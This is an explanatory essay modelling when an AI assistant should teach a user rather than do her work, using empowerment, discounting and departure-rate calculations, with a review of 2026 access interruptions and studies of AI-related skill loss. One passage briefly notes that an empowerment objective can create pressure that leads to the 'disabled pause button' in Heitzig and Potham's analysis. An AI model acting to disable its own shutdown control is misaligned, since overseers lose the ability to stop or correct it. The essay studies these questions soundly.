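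Both versions still need a list of possible goals, and the list can distort the result. If it includes forty ways of formatting a table and only one way of finding an error in the data, formatting will look like the more valuable skill. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that no one has to write the list. The distinctions between goals then come from the model of the world, which someone has to build or train, and they may be just as arbitrary.

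They worry most about that model, especially its account of human behavior. They warn that training could produce a convenient but wrong picture of the world, which they call "wishful thinking", and they want independent testers to attack the whole approach. If the assistant overestimates how well the biologist remembers what she doesn't practice, it will write all her programs and forecast no loss. If it overestimates how fast she learns, it will keep giving her lessons and expecting gains she doesn't make.

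## How the horizon and the AI's future availability change the answer

To forecast the biologist's power, an assistant needs a good account of how she learns. Its designers must also choose the discount factor γ, which sets how far ahead it looks, and δ, the chance per step that it leaves for good. A small illustrative model, with invented figures and not taken from any published paper, shows how much depends on these two numbers.

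### One course of lessons, worked through

Suppose the assistant has improved and can now write any of 32 programs on request, which gives the biologist 5 bits of empowerment. Alone she can write two, which is 1 bit. The assistant could spend a week, which is one step of the model, teaching her to write eight alone, or 3 bits. During that week it would write nothing for her, so she would have only her own 1 bit.

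| Her power in each later week | Assistant working | Assistant gone |
|---|---|---|
| After the course | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| Without the course | 5 bits | 1 bit |

She gives up $c = 5 - 1 = 4$ bits once, at the start, to take the course. She then gains the skill gap, $g = 3 - 1 = 2$ bits, in every later week when the assistant is gone. In later weeks when the assistant is working, the course makes no difference.

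The comparison therefore turns on how many weeks she will spend alone. The assistant is there in the first week, numbered 0, and the chance that it is still there $t$ weeks later is $(1-\delta)^t$. The chance that it has gone by then is $1-(1-\delta)^t$. Weighting each week by $\gamma^t$ and adding them up gives

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta} = \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

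$G$ is the expected number of weeks without the assistant, with distant weeks counting for less. Teaching gives her more power in total when

$$g\,G > c,$$

which with these figures means $G > 2$. Solving for δ gives the departure rate at which the two choices tie:

$$\delta^* = \frac{(c/g)(1-\gamma)^2}{\gamma\,[1-(c/g)(1-\gamma)]}.$$

| γ | Horizon | Gain from teaching at δ = 0.001 (cost: 4 bits) | Break-even δ per week | Chance, at break-even, that the assistant is gone within a year |
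|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 0.18 bits | 0.028 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 0.75 bits | 0.0058 | 26% |
| 0.99 | about 2 years | 18 bits | 0.0002 | 1% |

A δ of 0.001 a week is about 5% a year. At that rate, an assistant with γ = 0.99 should teach her and one with γ = 0.9 should write her programs, even if they agree about her, the course and their own chances of remaining available. The break-even rate falls more than a hundredfold between the first row and the last. A longer horizon leaves more time for the assistant to disappear and also includes more of the weeks after it does, so the two effects multiply.

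At γ = 0.99, teaching is better if there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that the assistant will be gone within ten years. Many people would put the chance higher than that. At γ = 0.9, teaching is better only if the assistant is more likely than not to disappear this year. Below γ = 2/3, teaching is never better, even if the assistant is certain to leave next week, because the future counts for so little. The setting γ = 0 that Ellis and colleagues use for their coding assistant is in that range.

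The figures also depend on how long a step is. If a step and the course each lasted a day, γ = 0.99 would mean a horizon of a little over three months, and the same break-even rate of 0.0002 per step would be about 7% a year.

### An assistant that never leaves

At δ = 0, the assistant multiplies the skill gap by zero, so $G$ is zero and doing the task beats teaching at every horizon, however large the gap is.

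The conclusion changes if the course also helps her while the assistant is working. Suppose it adds $e$ bits to her power in each week the assistant works, perhaps because she asks for better programs or notices broken ones. At δ = 0 the total gain is $e\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99e$ at γ = 0.99, so an extra 0.04 bits a week is enough to offset the 4 bits. The ability to recognize wrong programs, worth between 0.1 and 0.6 bits in the earlier calculation, would be more than enough. At γ = 0.9 the course must add 0.44 bits a week, and that ability adds this much only if the assistant makes mistakes fairly often.

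Over a long horizon, a permanent assistant makes lessons pointless only if the person's skill would add almost nothing to their joint work. That may be true of sorting a file, but it is much harder to believe of a research project.

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyze a case in which the person's skill always matters, because she makes the final judgment and the algorithm only chooses what she looks at. A doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection, and the algorithm picks the tests because it knows better than she does how useful each one is. The doctor interprets the results according to her own beliefs, and she corrects her beliefs about a test as she uses it.

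Their example has three tests, with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor thinks the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she badly overrates the first test, which is also the most informative. Leaving a test out adds the square of its true weight to her average squared error, and running it adds the square of her mistake about the weight. For the first test, leaving it out adds 0.09 and running it adds 0.25. The best choice for a single patient is to withhold that test and run the other two, for an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for running all three.

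Suppose, though, that she learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests her error drops to zero from the second patient on. With only the familiar two it stays at 0.09 for good, because she never gets a chance to learn the first test. Adding up the errors, the better teaching plan is ahead by the third patient. With discounting, it wins when γ is above 0.64. (Noti and colleagues call this factor δ and describe it as the algorithm's patience.)

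They prove that this pattern is general. For any two tests, either the more informative one is always the better choice, or there is a single level of patience above which it becomes so. For a learner whose error about a test shrinks by a constant factor $w$ each time she uses it, that level is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{D - I}{D - w^2 I},$$

where $I$ is how much more informative the better test is and $D$ is how much further off her initial belief about it is, both in squared units. In another of their examples, with $I = 0.84$ and $D \approx 2.13$, someone who learns at once needs γ above about 0.6. If each use removes only a tenth of her error, the formula gives 0.89. Slow learners get lessons only from patient algorithms.

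They also prove that at least one optimal plan never changes, so the algorithm loses nothing by choosing one set of tests at the start and keeping it. The same reasoning holds for the biologist when δ is constant. If the course is worth giving, it is worth giving now, because next week the assistant would face the same decision with one less week of benefit.

The two models treat the end of the relationship in opposite ways. Noti and colleagues point out that discounting can represent a chance of $1-\gamma$ in each round that the interaction ends. Nothing after the end counts, so a high chance of ending soon is a reason not to teach. In the biologist's model, her life goes on after the assistant leaves, and its departure is the main reason to have taught her. If a designer accounted for the risk of departure by lowering $\gamma$, the assistant would give less weight to the weeks when she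 would need the skill. The calculation therefore has to include the chance that the assistant leaves separately from $\gamma$.

### Learning, forgetting and relearning

The one-week course is a simplification, since people mostly learn by repeated practice and lose skill gradually. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, supply the kind of rule that Heitzig and Potham's objective would need. They simulate 1,000 workers whose skills lie between 0 and 1. When a worker does a task that uses a skill $s$, the skill rises to

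$$s + \alpha\,(1-s)\,r,$$

where $r$ is how much the task demands of that skill. The learning rate α is 0.05 when she works alone and 0.00105 when she uses the AI, about 48 times lower. On the most demanding tasks, a complete beginner would be halfway to full skill after about 14 attempts alone, or about 660 with the AI if she forgot nothing. Relying on the AI also wears skill away, at a rate that the researchers vary.

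Simulated workers in the "mixed" condition start with an even chance of using the AI, but end up using it for about 76% to 84% of tasks, depending on how fast skill fades. With no fading, they keep all their skill. They keep 0.79 of it at a fading rate of 0.001, 0.54 at 0.002, and 0.33 at 0.004. Yet their unaided performance on ordinary tasks drops by 15% over the same range. If real people resembled these workers, occasional tests on familiar work could therefore miss most of the loss. The researchers chose the rates for the simulation and don't offer them as estimates for humans.

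The paper proposes that AI systems should improve joint performance only as long as unaided performance isn't falling, but its results show a weakness in that rule. In the mixed condition, the measured rate of change is approximately zero for every fading rate, including the one that leaves workers with a third of their skill. This is because the rate is measured at the end of the simulation, when their skill has already settled at its low level. To detect the loss, the rule has to measure performance from before the decline.

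The AI in the simulation also never leaves, and is switched off only for short tests of what people can do alone. In the basic version, an assisted worker produces what the AI would have produced, so skill adds nothing alongside the AI, as in the biologist's model with $e = 0$. No combination of settings made the pair better than the stronger of the two alone. This follows almost directly from the rule, because a mixture of two performances can't beat the better one. When the researchers added a term that let human skill improve the assisted result, the pair beat both in 556 of 1,215 runs, but never when the AI was 90% reliable. They attribute this to the higher standard that a strong AI sets.

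Under the learning rule, the biologist starts learning as soon as her assistant disappears, because she then does every task alone. If solo practice is the only way to learn, practicing in advance loses her 4 bits a week, since she gives up the assistant's help. Waiting loses her at most 2 bits a week, and only if the assistant leaves. She should therefore wait, however likely the departure is. Advance lessons are worthwhile only if the assistant teaches her faster than she could teach herself afterwards, or if she needs to have the skill already when it leaves.

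Suppose she could recover the missing 2 bits on her own within 12 weeks after the assistant leaves. The skill gap then lasts 12 weeks instead of the rest of the horizon, which multiplies $G$ by $1-\gamma^{12}$. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001 that factor is 0.11, so the gain from the course falls from 18 bits to about 2. This is less than the 4 bits lost by choosing the course, so writing her programs is the better choice. The course is better again if she would need 25 weeks or more to recover the bits on her own.

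This seriously weakens the argument that she should always keep the skill. If she could relearn it from a good textbook within a few months, an assistant that does the work may well give her more power over the whole period. The case for teaching is much stronger for skills that take years to build, or that people can't practice safely after the failure, such as taking over a plant or landing an aircraft.

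### Outages and bad weeks

Many interruptions are temporary. Suppose the assistant is down in any given week with probability $q$, independently of other weeks. The gain from the course is then $g\,q\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $198q$ at γ = 0.99, so teaching is better when downtime is above about 2%, roughly one week a year. At γ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 22%, more than eleven weeks a year.

The break-even rate for permanent departures was 0.0002 a week, about a hundred times lower than for outages, because she loses the AI's help for every remaining week of the horizon after a departure but for only one week in an outage. Outages also matter less than the formula implies if her work can wait a week.

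The calculations so far add up bits. Under Heitzig and Potham's penalty of $2^{-\text{bits}}$ for each step, which makes weak periods count for more, the course looks better:

- The lesson week raises the penalty from 1/32 to 1/2, so the course costs 15/32.
- Each week alone carries a penalty of 1/8 if she has taken the course and 1/2 if she hasn't, so the course saves 3/8.
- Teaching wins when $G$ is above $(15/32)/(3/8) = 1.25$, where the plain sum required 2.

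The break-even δ at γ = 0.99 drops from about 0.0002 to 0.00013. But the lesson week is also a bad week, so it gets extra weight too. If the course took up all her time and left her with 0 bits, teaching would require $G > 5/2 = 2.5$ under the plain sum and $G > (31/32)/(3/8) \approx 2.58$ under the weighted version. In that case, the extra weight on bad weeks makes teaching slightly harder to justify.

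The weighting also favors more gradual lessons. Suppose the assistant spreads the course over two weeks and does enough of her work to leave her with 3 bits in each. In a plain sum, the total loss is the same, at 2 bits per week. With the weighting, each of those weeks adds only 3/32 to the penalty, and teaching is the better choice when $G$ is above about 0.5. An assistant that writes part of the program and leaves part to her scores far better under this objective than one that stops helping for a week.

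### Interruptions in 2026

The value of δ is partly an empirical question, and events in 2026 provide some evidence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then one of its newest models, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to it and to a sister model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

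The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At first, subscribers on several plans could use only half their weekly allowance on the model, and after 7 July they had to use credits. Someone who had planned her work around unlimited use would still have had less help than she expected.

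For a user who relied on Fable 5 alone, 19 days is about 5% of a year, above the 2% at which outages justify a lesson at γ = 0.99. However, Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. The biologist could have switched to one of them that evening, and her power would probably have fallen by a fraction of a bit, far less than the drop from 5 to 1. People also could not have lost much skill by relying on a model that had been out for three days. The episode is better evidence of how suddenly access can end, for reasons unrelated to the user, than of what happens to people who lose all AI help.

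A person may sometimes lose access to several AI models at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A government that restricts one company's best model may restrict its competitors' too, so counting suppliers can overstate how safe a person is from losing access.

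A commercial dispute nearly caused a second loss. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. After SpaceX bought the company that makes Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

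The cutoff never took effect. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. By then Cursor had been renamed Grok Build. The agreement also made more of OpenAI's models available there, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Even the planned cutoff would have been partial, because developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains.

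Scheduled retirements are more routine. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove those models from its developer service, and named a newer replacement for each. A program that still calls an old model gets an error, and the replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input. But a person who uses AI to write programs gets a more capable assistant, so counting each retirement as a departure would make δ far too high.

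### What δ should measure

These cases suggest that δ should be the chance that the biologist permanently loses all comparable help, with less warning than she needs to learn, and not just the chance that the model goes away.

Advance warning lets the assistant postpone teaching. If it always gets a week's notice of its departure, it can write her programs until the notice arrives and give the course in the final week. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, she still gains the full 18 bits, but the expected loss from the course drops from 4 bits to about 0.36 because the course comes late and may never happen, so waiting is better than teaching her today. Fable's users had no warning, while Cursor's had 76 days, which would be ample for a one-week course but far too little for a skill that takes two years.

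None of the three episodes counts as a departure under the stricter definition. This suggests that δ is low for a typical user of commercial AI, but doesn't show that it is zero. Suppose someone has used AI for 200 weeks without losing it for good. If the rate is constant, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on δ at 3/200, or 1.5% a week, about seventy times the break-even rate at γ = 0.99. A few years without a departure is therefore not enough evidence for an assistant with a long horizon to decide whether to teach.

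Personal events may raise δ more than anything AI companies do. The biologist might move to a laboratory that bans outside AI services, or lose the grant that pays for her subscription. A student who must take an exam without AI in June already knows when she will have to work without it. If the AI used the same δ for everyone, it would teach some people too much and others too little. Each person could describe their circumstances to it in a sentence.

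An assistant that is uncertain about δ shouldn't treat it as zero. Suppose it is 90% sure it will be available forever and sees a 10% chance that its departure rate is 1% a week. With γ = 0.99, the expected gain from the course is about 10 bits, more than twice what is lost by teaching it. The assistant should skip the course only if it is at least 96% sure it will always be available.

An unnecessary course wastes 4 bits, while leaving out a course she needed loses a net 14 bits at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. This difference favors assuming a somewhat higher δ than the evidence supports. Heitzig and Potham go much further, suggesting a minimum of $1-\gamma$, which would be 1% a week here, about fifty times the break-even rate.

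The assistant should limit its caution because she has many skills. Teaching her fifty of them for a week each would take almost a year, and most of the lessons would prepare her for weeks without the assistant that never come. The extra caution makes most sense for a few skills that are slow to recover and whose absence would do her serious harm.

### How assuming permanence makes absence costlier

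An assistant that assumes it will always be available writes the biologist's programs every week. If it then leaves, her empowerment falls from 5 bits to 1, whereas it would have fallen only to 3 if the assistant had taught her to program. She loses 4 bits a week instead of 2, which adds up to about 400 bits instead of 200 over the rest of the horizon, discounted at γ = 0.99.

The damage can grow while the assistant works. If she also forgets how to write the two programs she could write alone, she drops to 0 bits, and the gap between taking the course and not taking it widens from 2 bits to 3. The lesson week now means giving up 5 bits instead of 4, but the course is still more worthwhile than before. For an assistant with a positive δ, the break-even rate at γ = 0.99 would fall from about 0.00021 to 0.00017, so in a borderline case it would begin to teach. An assistant with δ set to zero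 multiplies the wider gap by zero, so her decline doesn't change what it does.

Meanwhile her behavior may seem to confirm the assumption. In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, workers whose skill faded faster also used the AI more. An assistant that learned about her from its own records would find that she always asks for the program and manages well, because it would have no records of how she does without its help. Switching it off would also look worse each year, both to her and to any system that counts her power. The same pressure leads to the disabled pause button in Heitzig and Potham's analysis.

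Widespread use of these assistants could also slow relearning. The course lost out when the biologist could relearn programming in 12 weeks, but she may have been counting on help from a colleague who programs well. If everyone's assistant assumes it will always be available, that colleague may be out of practice too. If relearning without the colleague's help took 30 weeks, the gain from the course at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001 would rise from about 2 bits to nearly 5, and the assistant should have taught the biologist. Each assistant could be right that its own user can safely let the skill go, as long as the others don't reach the same conclusion.

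## What experiments show about skill when AI does the work

The worked example assumed that a course of lessons leaves the biologist 2 bits stronger on the days she works alone. Researchers have looked for similar gaps in real people, usually by giving some participants an AI, then taking it away and testing everyone. Most of these studies test whether AI use keeps people from acquiring a skill, because the participants begin without it. Only one of the studies below follows people who were already experts when the AI was introduced, and it is observational.

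### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. An earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions during one semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward the students' grades.

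Only the practice period differed between classes, which the researchers assigned to three kinds of help:

- **Textbook.** Students had their course books and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Students also had a chat window, much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **GPT Tutor.** Students had the same window, but hidden instructions supplied the model with the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving the answer.

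Students with textbooks scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the textbook group averaged 32%. The GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower, a 17% reduction, and the GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 17% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that puts the true loss between about 3% and 30%. The researchers found no loss with GPT Tutor, but the same calculation can't exclude one of up to about 9%.

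GPT Base also made many mistakes. When the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", it was right 51% of the time. But its errors on a practice problem did little to predict students' scores on the matching exam problem, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a crutch, not from wrong answers misleading them. If they are right, a model that makes no mistakes would not remove the problem and might tempt students to rely on it more.

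GPT Tutor shows that an assistant can help people a great deal with their current work without reducing what they learn from it. But students who used it learned no more than those with a textbook, and teachers had to write a solution and a list of likely mistakes for every practice problem. An assistant helping the biologist write a program nobody has written before would have no such notes.

Students also misjudged how the tools affected them. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. An assistant that decides whether to teach by asking users how much they are learning would get wrong answers from both groups.

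Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial measures the effect of one practice period on a topic they had already seen. It doesn't show whether the GPT Base group was still behind at the end of the semester. A practice problem has no further use once a student has solved it, but the biologist wants her program. For her, the higher assisted score is a benefit to weigh against the lower unassisted one.

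### Programmers meeting a new library

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied a situation closer to the biologist's. They recruited 52 people who had used Python, a programming language, for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code, a timer that printed every second while other functions ran and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Participants then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

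The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a difference unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.01$). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.39$), although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

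The widest gap was in debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. People also need to debug when an assistant's code goes wrong, so the skill that suffered most matters even when they have the assistant.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used it. Half relied on it heavily:

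- Four had it write everything. They took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%.
- Four began with a question or two and ended by handing over all the code (22 minutes, 35%).
- Four repeatedly had it check or repair their code (31 minutes, 24%).

The other half kept thinking about the problem:

- Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors (22 minutes, 65%).
- Three asked for code together with an explanation (24 minutes, 68%).
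- Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood (24 minutes, 86%).

Weighting these averages by the number of people gives about 33% for the first half and 69% for the second. The engaged half therefore did as well as the people who had no AI. Their results seem to conflict with the idea that an explanation attached to a finished program teaches little. However, these people asked for their explanations, so they were already paying attention.

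The participants chose how to use the assistant, and the better programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The groups are also very small, and the best score comes from two people. So the comparison doesn't show that an assistant could raise a heavy delegator's score to 69% by changing how it responds.

Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, conditions closer to a deadline at work than to a course. Their assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered only when someone typed a question. They expect larger skill losses with tools that complete code or carry out whole tasks without a typed question, since writing a question takes some thought.

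People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, describes them as mostly junior. An expert who uses AI with an unfamiliar tool can fail to learn it, much as a beginner can.

Nobody took the quiz before the tasks, which is a weakness. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that tested people alone before and after a period in which they could request simulated AI help. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Again, the people who asked may have differed from those who didn't, although the first test gives some idea of where each person started.

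Longer records suggest that the harm doesn't fall on everyone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A particular pattern in practice records was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The researchers suggest that competitions held without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. These findings are correlational, so they don't show whether AI slowed anyone down.

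### Giving up sooner

The biologist might keep her skill but still achieve less alone because she stops trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) ran three randomized experiments to test this with people in the United States recruited online. One of two groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

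In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, with or without AI, before taking a test. On the test, the AI group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach three. The final analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other, so it compared nearly everyone who had used AI with the abler part of the group that hadn't.

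Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, and dealt with this problem by first testing everyone on three easy fractions. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions those participants had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost access to the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77%), which is still unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.019$). The AI group skipped 10% of problems against 7%, a difference that could be chance. The third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension. After five questions with AI, participants solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. Scores were therefore lower after AI use in all three experiments, but the evidence that AI use makes people give up more is good for reading and doubtful for fractions.

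How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Those who asked for answers also skipped problems more often and did worse than they had on the initial test.

The remaining 12% reported not using the AI at all, so their experience was in effect the same as the comparison group's. Yet they solved 89% of the test problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. People who ignore an assistant must differ from other people in some way, such as ability or interest, that the easy initial test didn't detect. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between those who wanted hints and those who wanted answers.

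Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of persistence. An AI that finishes a task in seconds may change people's sense of how long the task should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. Either process could reinforce itself, as each request for an answer makes the next more attractive. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar proposal, a "cognitive debt cycle" in which delegation weakens students' ability to work alone and so increases their reliance. The experiments can't test for such cycles because the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and people were tested immediately. Participants also had nothing at stake, and they might have persisted with the fractions if their salaries had depended on it.

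Online experiments of this kind also have trouble keeping participants from using AI when they aren't supposed to. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help. If people who had just lost their assistant were more likely to open another one, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

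If the effect on persistence lasts, the biologist would immediately be less competent without the assistant, because she would fail at some programs she could have written. She would also relearn more slowly after losing it, because relearning consists mostly of trying.

### Essays and brain activity

The best-known study in this area is probably the least informative about skill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three groups, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each group completed three sessions while the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

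The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at recalling what they had written. When ChatGPT users switched to writing alone, they did not fully match the pattern of people who had written alone from the start. The researchers called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also object that the original paper reports a very large number of comparisons without making clear how it corrected for them, and that some analyses by essay topic use only two to four essays per group. The paper reports opposite results in two places for quoting accuracy in the fourth session. That session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity could explain some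 of the change, and no group returned to a familiar topic with the same tool for comparison.

Stanković and colleagues point out that people who had used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had used nothing, so relying on a tool did not by itself weaken recall. They also argue that remembering a sentence from an essay is a poor measure of whether someone can write another one. A person who didn't write a sentence will have trouble quoting it, whether or not her writing has got worse. Stanković and colleagues find no strong evidence in the study that using the AI made people perform worse.

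Kosmyna has been more careful than some of the headlines, saying in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025) that the results don't show "dumbness in the brain" and can't establish whether habitual use changes thinking in the long term. The study was one of the few attempts to follow the same people for months, but it did not measure their writing skill in a way that would show a loss.

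### Doctors who already had the skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the main evidence on skill atrophy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of skill, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

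In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined at random whether the doctor had the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points), according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary and critique by a Stanford gastroenterologist. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

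Other measures moved less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after.

The design leaves several other explanations open. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients entered the non-AI group at random. But the later group had more men, and adenomas turned up more often in men, which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for such differences, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

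The researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which Zhou thinks could make a significant difference. If the doctors were busier in the later months, they might have looked less carefully without losing any skill. The researchers also had too few examinations to track individual doctors, so the average could hide a few who declined sharply.

According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said the decline was larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors could be affected. But if a center's rate was high partly by luck in the first three months, it would tend to fall in the next three even if nothing had changed. Without a comparison center that never received the tool, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

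Even if the drop was real and the AI caused it, it may reflect a change in how doctors search rather than atrophy in the usual sense. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when they had a detection tool. Doctors who learn to wait for the tool to mark a growth may search less widely on days without it. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost ability to recognize adenomas could take far longer to restore.

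The result also bears on the proposal to hand some tasks back to people so that they stay in practice. These doctors still performed an average of about 34 unaided examinations each in the later three months. If the decline was real, that practice was not enough to prevent it.

It is unclear whether patients were worse off. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such tools and 36.7% without. Suppose a tool raises doctors' detection rate by 8 points when it is on and lowers the same doctors' rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group would then benefit if doctors used the tool in more than about 43% of examinations. However, the 8- and 6-point figures come from different doctors, and the tools don't help everywhere. In a trial at Zhou's own hospital, the detection rate was 40.1% with a tool and 41.8% without, a difference that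 could be due to chance.

### When people kept what they gained

Some evidence suggests, by contrast, that workers can learn from AI assistance. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support staff whose AI system suggested responses during conversations. Shen and Tamkin report that the system raised the number of issues staff resolved by 15% on average. When it went down, less experienced staff kept gains they had made with it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. Outages are a useful test because they happen without warning during ordinary work.

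In some studies, people did not keep the gains they made with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that better performance with AI on tasks such as writing emails did not carry over to later tasks that people did alone.

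Repetition may explain the difference. A support worker sees many good answers to similar questions and can reuse them, while a consultant who receives one finished analysis has little to imitate next time. The biologist would be like the support worker if her programs were much alike and she read them, but more like the consultant if she ran each one without reading it.

AI tools designed for teaching also do better than open chatbots. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help by 1.85%. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025),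 researchers replaced ordinary homework with guided GPT-4 sessions in a randomized trial in four high school English classes. Learning didn't suffer, and one group learned significantly more. Four classes are too few to say much about the size of the benefit.

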